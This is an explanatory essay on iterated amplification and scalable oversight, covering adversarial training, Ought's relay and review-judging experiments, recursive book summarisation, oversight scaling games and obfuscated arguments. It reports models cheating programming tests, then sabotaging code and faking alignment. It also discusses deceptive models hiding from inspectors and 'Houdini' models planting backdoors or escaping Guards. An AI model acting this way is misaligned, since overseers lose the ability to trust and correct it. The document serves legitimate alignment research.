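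*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried the method on a model that continued short stories. A classifier filtered out continuations in which somebody got injured, and people used a tool to look for injuries that the classifier missed. Adversarial training made the remaining failures harder to find but didn't eliminate them. The task was also easier than Christiano's in one respect, because people can usually tell whether a character has been hurt.

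The search becomes easier if the adversary only has to *describe* a dangerous input. Suppose X would misbehave only after seeing a message with a digital signature that nobody can forge today. The adversary can't produce the message, but it can describe a situation in which X receives one. Christiano suggested penalising X for bad behaviour on such descriptions, which he called pseudo-inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the idea and adopts Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour, a minimum standard set so that people can be happy with a model that always meets it and gets a high reward on average. To apply the penalty, an amplified version of X would have to inspect the ordinary version and work out how it would behave on inputs that nobody can produce.

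Another approach is verification, which tries to prove that *no* input makes X behave badly. The proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, and the lack of one was the reason for trying amplification. Christiano suggested a solution that resembles the induction itself. If developers trusted a slow model of the amplified system, they could use it as the definition when they verified the next X, then use that X to build the next trusted overseer. They would still need to trust the first model, but it might be weak enough, or answer few enough kinds of question, for somebody to check it thoroughly. A commenter replied that this might work in theory but would take a great deal of computation, since most verification methods evaluate the definition an enormous number of times.

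Transparency tools help people understand what happens inside a network, so they can look for problems without searching through inputs. Christiano compared a model's developers to aliens who raise humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always cooperate, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test their behaviour. But if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Christiano thought the tools might not have to cover every possible input, because training makes a part of the network intelligent only if it does something useful on the training data. Any intelligence that the network could later use against people should therefore already be active, and perhaps visible, during training.

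If the tools found bad intentions, developers would want to train them away, but doing this repeatedly might remove only the ones the tools can detect. Christiano thought that developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Hubinger's assessment

In 2020, Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building advanced AI. He judged each by four criteria, two concerning alignment and two concerning competitiveness.

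| Criterion | Question | What the answer depends on for imitative amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really tried to do well on the training objective? | Whether HCH is aligned, and so on who H is and how H goes about answering |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that tries to do this? | Whether the amplified system can detect dangerous models or prevent them |
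| Training competitiveness | Could a developer with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing it? | How efficiently a model learns by imitating language, and how often it passes the safety checks |
| Performance competitiveness | Could the finished model do the work people want from advanced AI? | Whether a tree of people can solve problems that seem to need flashes of insight |

Imitative amplification does not fully pass any of these tests. Hubinger was most hopeful about outer alignment, because the limit consists entirely of people and developers can influence what those people do. He found approval-based amplification harder to guarantee anything about, because its limit also contains models trained to win approval, which may have learned to game it. He thought imitation would probably be an efficient way to learn intellectual work, but not fine control of a robot's hands.

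Imitative amplification needs an additional safeguard for inner alignment. The most worrying kind of inner misalignment is deception, where a model with some other goal behaves well during training because it expects this to help it later. Hubinger considered having the amplified system inspect X, the model being trained, whenever X's training target changes. The inspector would then always be at least as strong as the system X had been learning to imitate. But X might become stronger than that system by finding a more efficient way to get the same answers, and even a weaker X might be able to hide its deception. Inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception before X began hiding it.

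The alternative is to make the inspection part of the loss, as in relaxed adversarial training. X would then learn throughout training to avoid whatever the inspector flags as dangerous, which might prevent deception from ever developing. But X might also learn to look safe to the inspector without being safe.

Hubinger hoped the inspector could look for something simpler than honesty, namely whether the model is "myopic". A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, without considering the answer's consequences. It would therefore have no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal. Checking for myopia might be easier than recognising every possible deception, but it too depends on transparency tools that could do the checking.

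### What flawed rewards taught models in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on a failure of distillation by reward. Its researchers started with a pretrained language model and told it how to cheat on programming tests, either in specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their tests were easy to cheat on.

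The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a programming agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work, including code from the research project. The tests had failed to penalise cheating, but they had not rewarded any of the other behaviours. The model had somehow generalised from cheating to much worse behaviour.

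This is direct evidence against assuming that a model trained on a slightly wrong reward will be only slightly misaligned. It is most relevant to approval-based amplification, where the amplified system's rating replaces the programming tests. If X learns to fool the rating, it may also become misaligned on questions where the trick doesn't work. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether amplification preserves alignment, because it used a fixed set of tests instead of a group of helpers to judge the model.

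The researchers next trained the model to behave well in ordinary conversations. It then seemed aligned in chat, which hid the fact that it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on what its instructions imply about the rewarded behaviour, which a loss or reward formula doesn't describe.

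The setting was partly artificial, since the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating would be rewarded. METR's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol don't confirm that the same process occurs in ordinary training, because METR didn't trace that model's cheating to a flawed reward.

Both results also matter for the start of the induction. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues began with an untrained X, which had no goals. A developer who used iterated amplification today would probably begin with an existing language model because it already has so much knowledge. If earlier reinforcement learning had given that model habits like those in Anthropic's experiment, X would already be misaligned when H asked it for help in the first round of amplification.

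## What have experiments found?

Much of the argument about iterated amplification rests on thought experiments, but since 2018 researchers have also tested parts of it on puzzles, groups of people and language models. They first had to find out whether the basic loop works, because X learns from answers that earlier versions of X helped to produce, which could have made training unstable or far too slow.

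### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle, including the repeated permutations described earlier. They replaced H with a short program that split each kind of question in a fixed way.

| Puzzle | How the program splits a question | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Ask for half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
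| Find the value of a variable that may depend on two others | Ask for the values of those two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
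| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

In the third puzzle, an input has six binary digits. A pattern that fixes two of them and leaves four blank matches 16 inputs, so splitting the question until no blanks remain would take 16 look-ups. But once X can correctly give the totals for patterns with three blanks, H only has to add two of those totals.

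For comparison, the researchers trained models on the correct answers in the ordinary way. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly, with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used only the queries in the table. The puzzles grew from 8 elements to 64 during training. The researchers made them harder whenever X could predict at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, a rule that didn't require the correct answers either.

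The network puzzle's method is the most unusual because H gets at least one of its two suggestions for the next point by asking X the same question H is trying to answer, much as Hugh does when he looks for the best transit plan. This worked in a puzzle where H could check the suggestions, but the experiment didn't test cases where a suggestion can be persuasive but wrong.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They also expect realistic tasks to need far more queries, because predicting those people's decisions might take a good language model. The puzzles also involve no value judgements. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from a target that changes as the model improves, but they hardly bear on Yudkowsky's worries about what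 a large group of helpers might do.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought wanted to find out whether people can split real tasks. In the second half of 2018, it extended its app Mosaic so that several people could answer questions and subquestions in a tree, and it built a new app, Relay, which passes a single piece of work from one person to the next (Ought, 2018).

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had the idea for the relay. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 programmers volunteered to play between September and November 2018. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both some insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of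 notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The website checked the final answer.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The relay's time was spread unevenly, though. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people, so many of the failures were problems that people had barely begun. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is *probably* less efficient than working alone.

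The individual problems are more informative than the total. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a mistake in one line of the code because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes. In another case, the website rejected an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. Players had a much easier time with a problem called Prize Strings, where they quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer in three attempts.

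One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The participant made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem. But finding a bug often requires that understanding, so participants could not always prepare such jobs for each other.

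Critics of amplification think the relay confirmed what they expected from working in companies. Some repeat a participant's account that progress mostly didn't build up, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If that happened often, the successes are weak evidence for dividing the work. Defenders reply that Ought chose ambitious tests whose success would have supported a safety argument but whose failure wouldn't refute the approach. That is fair, but it also means that researchers learned rather little from the failures. Goldhaber said he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

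A relay also differs from amplification because its players work in a chain and inherit everything earlier players wrote, while H's helpers answer separate questions and H sees only their answers. The unfixed bug is still a warning, because H could have the same difficulty with a mistake that is visible only to someone who understands several pieces together.

### From doing the work to judging it

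In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to split up tasks to asking them to split up the *evaluation* of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Splitting any interesting task had produced extremely large trees of subtasks. If experts or models can already give good answers, people don't need to reproduce that work in small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And a model that can't copy people exactly needs some measure of which answers are better, which an evaluation provides. Others have given much the same reasons for approval-based amplification.

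Ought tested this with a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters, much less than the full review. Two experts have read the whole review. One answers honestly, and the other tries to trick the judge with a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answer each question, and a new judge uses the same procedure to decide which reply to believe. Nobody may lie about what the text says or where a quotation appears in it.

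By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of their strategies relied on the particular rules or on the fact that the texts were music reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested the more general strategy of first asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers. Ought considered this and several other strategies promising, but none sufficient on its own.

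The trees also remained too large. If every judge asks all six questions, there are 42 subquestions after two levels. One real tree reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 people worked on it for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one branch to explore and conceded the rest. This makes the game short enough to finish, but the result depends on the honest expert picking a branch that will reveal the other's mistake.

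### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, with several subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine it.

Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Each step had at least four judges. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

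The researchers collected 2,722 judgements and then chose the pass mark for each version of the test to keep false claims out.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the main claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

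Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. Both kinds of argument helped, but adding subclaims made no clear difference, even though some judges in that version could read more text. This result is disappointing for amplification, which needs a second level of helpers to add something to the first.

The 69% accuracy also comes from the most favourable settings Ought could find after seeing the data. With these settings, a step's score was close to the estimate of its most sceptical judge. When Ought used the median judge's estimate and a different pass mark, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

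So many true claims were rejected partly because every step had to pass. The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. If steps pass independently, a 42% chance that a whole argument passes means that each step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 13 steps would pass about 7% of the time. Larger trees might do better because each step could be simpler, but Ought's steps were still too complicated for many judges.

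One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included "rich kids" and "brats", which suggest teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had a college degree, but no short quotation made this clear. In another case, the subclaims were that a reviewer was pleased that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that he was pleased the political statements were spreading, but he actually wanted people to see the film's artistic view of history. Judges didn't notice the difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

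Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without saying that it is good. Each sentence is weak evidence by itself, so a judge who sees only two or three of them has little reason to accept the claim.

Ought proposed remedies for most of these problems, including larger trees and rebuttals in the second expert's own words. It also warned against applying the results to claims in general, because its employees had written the claims and chosen ones that suited this kind of argument. Ought later turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them.

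### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI ran the most ambitious test of decomposition as a way to train a model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. To judge a summary directly, a person would have to read the book, which makes each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

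The method cuts a book into short passages and has the model summarise each one. It then joins several summaries, has the model summarise those, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. For example, if each stage cuts the text to an eighth of its length, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 12,500, then to about 1,600 and finally to about 200. The model also sees earlier summaries from the same stage, so it has some idea of what has already happened.

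At each stage, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two written by the model. A second model learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People saw only the text being summarized, which at later stages consisted of model-written summaries. This let them work quickly, but they could not tell when one of those summaries had misreported the book.

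To test the final summaries, the researchers picked 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. This was a much better check than anything in the training, because the raters knew what happened in the book.

The best model's summaries received a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries included many important events but often read like a list of them. They were also rated much lower than the individual stages, as one would expect if errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

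Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Splitting also makes it easy to lose details that seem trivial until the end of a mystery novel. Wu and colleagues add that a slow build-up of love or resentment may be a major theme of a book even if no single sign of it belongs in a chapter summary. They thought that a model might learn a better way to split the text, but that this might not solve every such problem.

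More training on the upper stages didn't help. A model trained only on the first few passages of each book, and on the step that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every stage. Among the largest models trained on every stage, the last was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suggested that errors from lower stages made the upper ones hard to learn, and that they might have chosen a poor order of training. However, skills learned on small parts of a book carried over surprisingly well to whole books.

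The experiment also compared imitation with reward. On short passages, training on 5,000 example summaries plus 5,000 comparisons produced a model about as good as training on 10,000 examples. With twice as much data, the combination was clearly better than examples alone, and each comparison took people only a third as long as writing an example. This supports the view that once X is reasonably good, judging answers can train it more efficiently than demonstrating them. The experiment provides little evidence about the danger that X will learn to fool the judge, since a bad summary of a short passage is easy to spot.

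Wu and colleagues consider their method a form of iterated amplification, but it leaves out two parts of the full scheme. A fixed rule split the books, so neither people nor the model had to decide which subquestions to ask. The researchers also didn't train a model to go straight from a book to its final summary. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so the finished system still had to go through every stage.

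### Language models that split questions

Researchers have also trained or prompted language models to do the splitting. In 2019, Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" into parts. The system looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of such questions correctly.

Ought also tried estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in a certain tiny frog, which can be answered by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 chose the same steps as a person only 15% of the time, even after Ought put the examples into a rigid format. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

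In experiments reported on EleutherAI's blog, GPT-3 could do some arithmetic tasks only by decomposing them into smaller ones. A person would split long arithmetic in the same way, so these tasks are among the easiest to divide.

Two projects from 2023 examined models' reasoning as well as their final answers. Reppert and colleagues at Ought had people inspect the steps a language model took to answer questions about research papers. When an answer was wrong, they looked for the step that had failed and improved it, often by splitting it into smaller steps. This raised accuracy, but people needed correct answers to know where to look. That would be a serious limitation for a transit plan, where the main difficulty is recognizing that the answer is wrong.

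Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can pick an answer first and then write an argument for it. To prevent this, the researchers had separate copies of the model answer subquestions without seeing the original question, so that those copies couldn't aim for a particular conclusion. The reasoning was more faithful than when one copy reasoned through everything, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. This is an argument for amplification, since H can learn more from an answer if H can trust the steps behind it. But distillation discards those steps, so the benefit applies to the amplified system but doesn't automatically extend to X.

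Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in late 2025, work more like strong HCH. The developer stores a long document outside the model, where it acts like text behind a pointer. The model writes short programs to look at parts of the document and can call copies of itself on those parts. This lets it handle documents far longer than it could read at once. The method shows that models can now choose their own subquestions, which the book summarisers never had to do. But it mainly improves how a model uses its existing abilities, and it has been tested on questions with known answers.

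### Overseeing a more capable model

Amplification also depends on whether the amplified system can judge X as both become more capable. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a weaker system that can accurately judge a stronger one could give it useful training feedback. Tests of oversight are therefore relevant to amplification even if they involve no training.

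In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often an overseer succeeds against a more capable opponent. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the models' general ability by their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. A 400-point difference means the stronger model should win about ten out of eleven votes.

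| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Calculated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden killer among them | The Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | The Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | The Guard | 9.4% |

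The success rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate did best, largely because, on the main set of questions, more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading the judge. But on another set, more capable judges also did hardly any better. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work. Among programs that worked, a stronger model's sabotage was no harder to detect.

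The calculated rates are for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first Guard and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either player. A model's chance of winning then follows from the usual Elo formula:

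chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400)).

| Number of stages | Overall success if the game is even | Overall success if the game favours the Guard by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If the game is even, smaller steps make the Guard more likely to fail, because a small disadvantage still leaves it with less than a 50% chance at every stage. If the game favours the Guard, two stages are better than one, but four are worse than two because there are more chances to fail. This resembles Christiano's condition for reliability amplification, where each round has to remove more errors than it adds. It also suggests that very small steps aren't enough to make iterated amplification safe, and that H and the copies need a real advantage over the model they are judging.

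These figures aren't estimates of how often amplification would fail. The Guards had none of the helpers H would have, and the Houdinis were told to win, whereas amplification is meant to produce an X that isn't hostile. Engels and colleagues also calculated the nested results from single games and trained no models. Pretending to escape in a wargame is different from escaping, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation is most useful for showing what has to be true of each round and how quickly a small chance of failure grows over several rounds.

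A stronger model can learn something from weaker supervisors. In their experiments on combining small models by weighted votes, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the group only on easy questions and had it label hard ones. They then trained a larger model on these labels. Improving the group raised the larger model's results slightly, by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of question and by about 2.3% on others. This setup resembles one round of amplification and distillation, except that the small models vote instead of dividing the work.

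People can also work with a model that knows more than they do. In a "sandwiching" experiment, non-experts use an AI to do a task that experts can check afterwards. The non-experts may use any method, as long as they don't see the experts' answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People who talked with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. This is encouraging for the amplification step, though a multiple-choice question already lists the right answer, and the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

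Sceptics compare sandwiching to a business owner asking a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a lawyer will usually get a better contract than the two can write together. H would often be like the owner, knowing what the city's residents value but not which facts about trams matter to them.

### Has anyone run the whole loop?

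A full test of iterated amplification would have people and copies of X split an open-ended task, train X on the combined answers, and repeat this several times without an external score for training. None of these experiments did that. The 2018 puzzle experiments ran the loop most fully, but a program did H's job. The book summaries came closest to an open-ended task with human judges, but the extra training at higher stages didn't help, and no single model learned to do the whole task. Developers now run many rounds of loops like the one for GLM-4.5, but a reward or a checker determines which answers the model learns from.

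Researchers could run such a test without knowing the right answers during training. As with the book summaries, experts could rate the results afterwards, and the ratings would be kept out of the training data. If the ratings kept rising for several rounds, to a level that neither H nor the original model could reach alone, that would be the first strong evidence for the central claim. If X's agreement with the amplified system rose while the experts' ratings stayed flat or fell, the loop would be teaching X to reproduce H's mistakes.

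## Which questions can decomposition not reach, and what has been proposed for them?

In November 2021, Christiano wrote in reply to a reader that iterated amplification remained a plausible way to train models with superhuman abilities, though nobody had fully worked out the algorithm. But he now saw limits on what such models could do. Data can give a model knowledge that no tree of helpers would ever produce, and the tree can't usefully grow beyond what the model itself can work through. These limits had led him to other training methods, which he considered close relatives of amplification.

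### Knowledge that nobody can check

Christiano described the first limit in 2020 and called it "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict tomorrow's passenger numbers might also be right about next year's. Everything else is inaccessible. Developers can train a model to predict what somebody will say, because they can wait and hear it, but they can't check whether the model is right about what that person is thinking.

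One of his examples is translation. Suppose a model trains on plenty of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but no text appears in both and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each. It presumably learns a good deal about what *qapla* means, since that helps it predict the surrounding words. But people can't tell a good translation from a bad one, so they can't reward the good ones.

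Suppose the human expert, H, tries to find out by amplification whether *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". H gives one Klingon sentence to each of 1,000 helpers. Each sentence favours "great success" very slightly, by odds of 1.01 to 1. If the sentences are independent evidence, the combined odds are

1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000 to 1,

which practically settles the question. But a helper who starts undecided and reads one sentence should be only 50.2% confident. If the helpers round to whole percentages, they all report 50% and H learns nothing. If they share a small bias and all report 49%, H will confidently choose the wrong meaning.

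Each helper also has to understand the rest of the sentence, whose other words pose the same problem. A neural network deals with this by changing its parameters slightly for each passage it is trained on. It doesn't have to store the passages, so it may be unable to cite them when H asks for evidence. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, suggests that the brain may store human skills similarly, in its connections.

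Training H helps with some of this. Hubinger notes that the people in the tree can be trained, so developers who wanted a French translator could use fluent French speakers. But Christiano expected models to learn more and more that no human knows, for example by trying out plans and seeing what works. A model that has run ten million simulated tram networks might reliably predict that a certain layout will cause delays without being able to explain why.

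Christiano thought that being limited to accessible information would matter in competition. He imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured number. It would neglect everything it couldn't measure, so its software would become impossible to maintain and its customers would lose patience. People with the same limit might lose to AI systems in the same way. They would need to know whether a plan leaves them in a good position, and that information may be inaccessible. For a harmful AI, any long-term goal it can plan for would be enough, such as its total reward over the next 50 years.

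He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own as AI systems became more capable, though he still called amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". One reviewer was more pessimistic and suspected that safety would always reduce performance somewhat, because an amplified system has to work out what a person would come up with, while an unaligned one can reason directly about its goal.

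How soon the limit matters depends on how "alien" the knowledge of AI systems turns out to be. In *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer session, Christiano listed this among the important questions that nobody had written up properly. He noticed that researchers who prefer experiments to theory tended to be more optimistic about it.

### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

The second limit appeared in experiments with debate, where a person judges between two opposing models. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people play both debaters and argue about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

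In formal logic, there is a simple recipe. Suppose F is a false claim, such as "this tram line will pay for itself". The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, that neither side can settle, such as "most of today's drivers would use the line". The argument has two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to attack. With a similar trick, the dishonest debater can split the two steps into four, still with exactly one mistake. Each further round doubles the number of steps.

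| Rounds of splitting | Steps | Chance that checking 1,000 random steps finds the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |

The honest debater can object that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. A step the judge picks at random will always be right in the correct argument and almost always right in the obfuscated one. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step for the honest side to win.

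The honest debater could try to explain why the other argument looks suspicious, and this may work in simple cases. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater can't point to the range where this is false, but might persuade the judge that failing to find a mistake in this type of argument is very little evidence that it is correct. In physics, however, an expert may distrust an argument only because the approach feels messy compared with the many problems they have solved before. The judge can't check that feeling, just as H can't check a feel for Klingon.

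Amplification has the same problem when H divides a question into subquestions that the model, X, doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 steps to be right and X is 99.9% sure of each. If the errors were independent, all the steps would be right about 37% of the time. But an obfuscated argument always contains a wrong step, while a sound one contains none. H receives the same 1,000 reports in both cases and can tell them apart only by working through the whole tree.

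### Why this limits the size of the tree

The original hope for debate was that a judge could evaluate an enormous tree of arguments by seeing only one path through it, because the honest model would lead the judge straight to any mistake. Irving and colleagues proved that this works for problems in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano describe an extension to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake.

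They think that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, as real models are, one can trust only their conclusions about problems in the much smaller class MA. For these problems, the model can write out a complete proof of polynomial length, and a judge who may use random numbers can check it in polynomial time. Debate is then unnecessary, because a second model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step of the proof.

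The tree can therefore be far too large for a person to read, but it can't be much larger than the model could write out. This limit matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may become infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. If the human version's length were the cube of the AI version's, for example, 10,000 steps would become a trillion.

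Arguments that can survive a few mistakes are much easier to check. If a conclusion fails only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong, checking 100 random steps of a failed argument will catch a mistake at least 99.4% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that for many important decisions, every argument was too fragile for random checks and too long to check in full.

### Changing what people judge

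Researchers have proposed several ways around these limits. Most of them still need people to judge pieces of something, but the pieces are different.

| Method | What people judge | Do they have to judge pieces of the model's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative generalisation | Whether the model's assumptions are plausible, and what follows from them | Yes, because the assumptions may be too long for one person to read |
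| Recursive reward modelling | Results, with help from assistants | They judge pieces of the evaluation, but not of the plan |
| Debate, including prover–estimator debate | The small claim on which the dispute ends | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Example answers that they can check | Not in principle |

### Imitative generalisation

In ordinary training, people supply the answers and the network decides how to extend them to new cases. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a method of Christiano's in which people control that decision as well. The computer searches for a set of notes, *z*, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known data. It looks for the notes with the highest value of

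log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

*P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes before seeing any data. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability people would assign to the correct answer *y* for an example *x* if they believed the notes. The sum covers all the examples. People can't make millions of these judgements, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.

In Barnes's example, every husky in a collection of dog photos is standing on snow. A network might learn that a husky is anything with white pixels in the bottom half of the picture, and then fail on huskies that stand on grass. Notes that describe a husky as "white at the bottom" and notes that describe it as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog fit these photos equally well, so the sum is the same for both. The first term is higher for the description of the dog, because people find it much more plausible. People then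 use the higher-scoring notes to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate those labels.

The method could also recover the evidence that H's 1,000 helpers lost. Christiano suggested notes that explain what Klingon phrases mean and help people guess the next word. If the correct notes make people's guesses very slightly better on average, this advantage will add up over the whole collection of text, so nobody has to notice it in any single sentence. People could then use the same notes to judge translations.

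It is much less clear what the notes should look like. A text that contained everything a network knows about images would be extremely long, and people would need something like amplification or debate to use it. Searching for the best text is also hard, because a sentence can't be improved by tiny changes the way a network's parameters can. Nobody knows whether words could explain what a model has learned about protein folding.

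The notes could instead be a second neural network with labels on its parts. One part, for example, might be labelled as a detector of dogs' ears. People wouldn't have to know how it detects them, just as a blind person could use a list of detected ears, tails and coats without examining every pixel of the picture. The labels might be wrong, for instance if the "husky" detector actually detects snow. People might notice that it responds without any input from the ears or tail and reject the label as implausible, but this would be much harder in a network that uses unfamiliar concepts.

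Notes can also predict well without explaining anything. In a list of fruit, for example, they could simply include the claim that the next Klingon word is the one for "pineapple". People ought to find such notes implausible, but that requires good judgement about very complicated notes, which Christiano said he had no credible way to represent. He also thought that the method had basically the same upper limit as amplification, which is what HCH could do, and by late 2021 it was clear to him that the method didn't handle every case.

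### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people judge what an agent achieves. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge without help. The assistants then help them judge a more capable agent, which can later become an assistant. To help judge an agent's work on a tram network, one assistant might measure the delays, another might audit the accounts and a third might interview residents.

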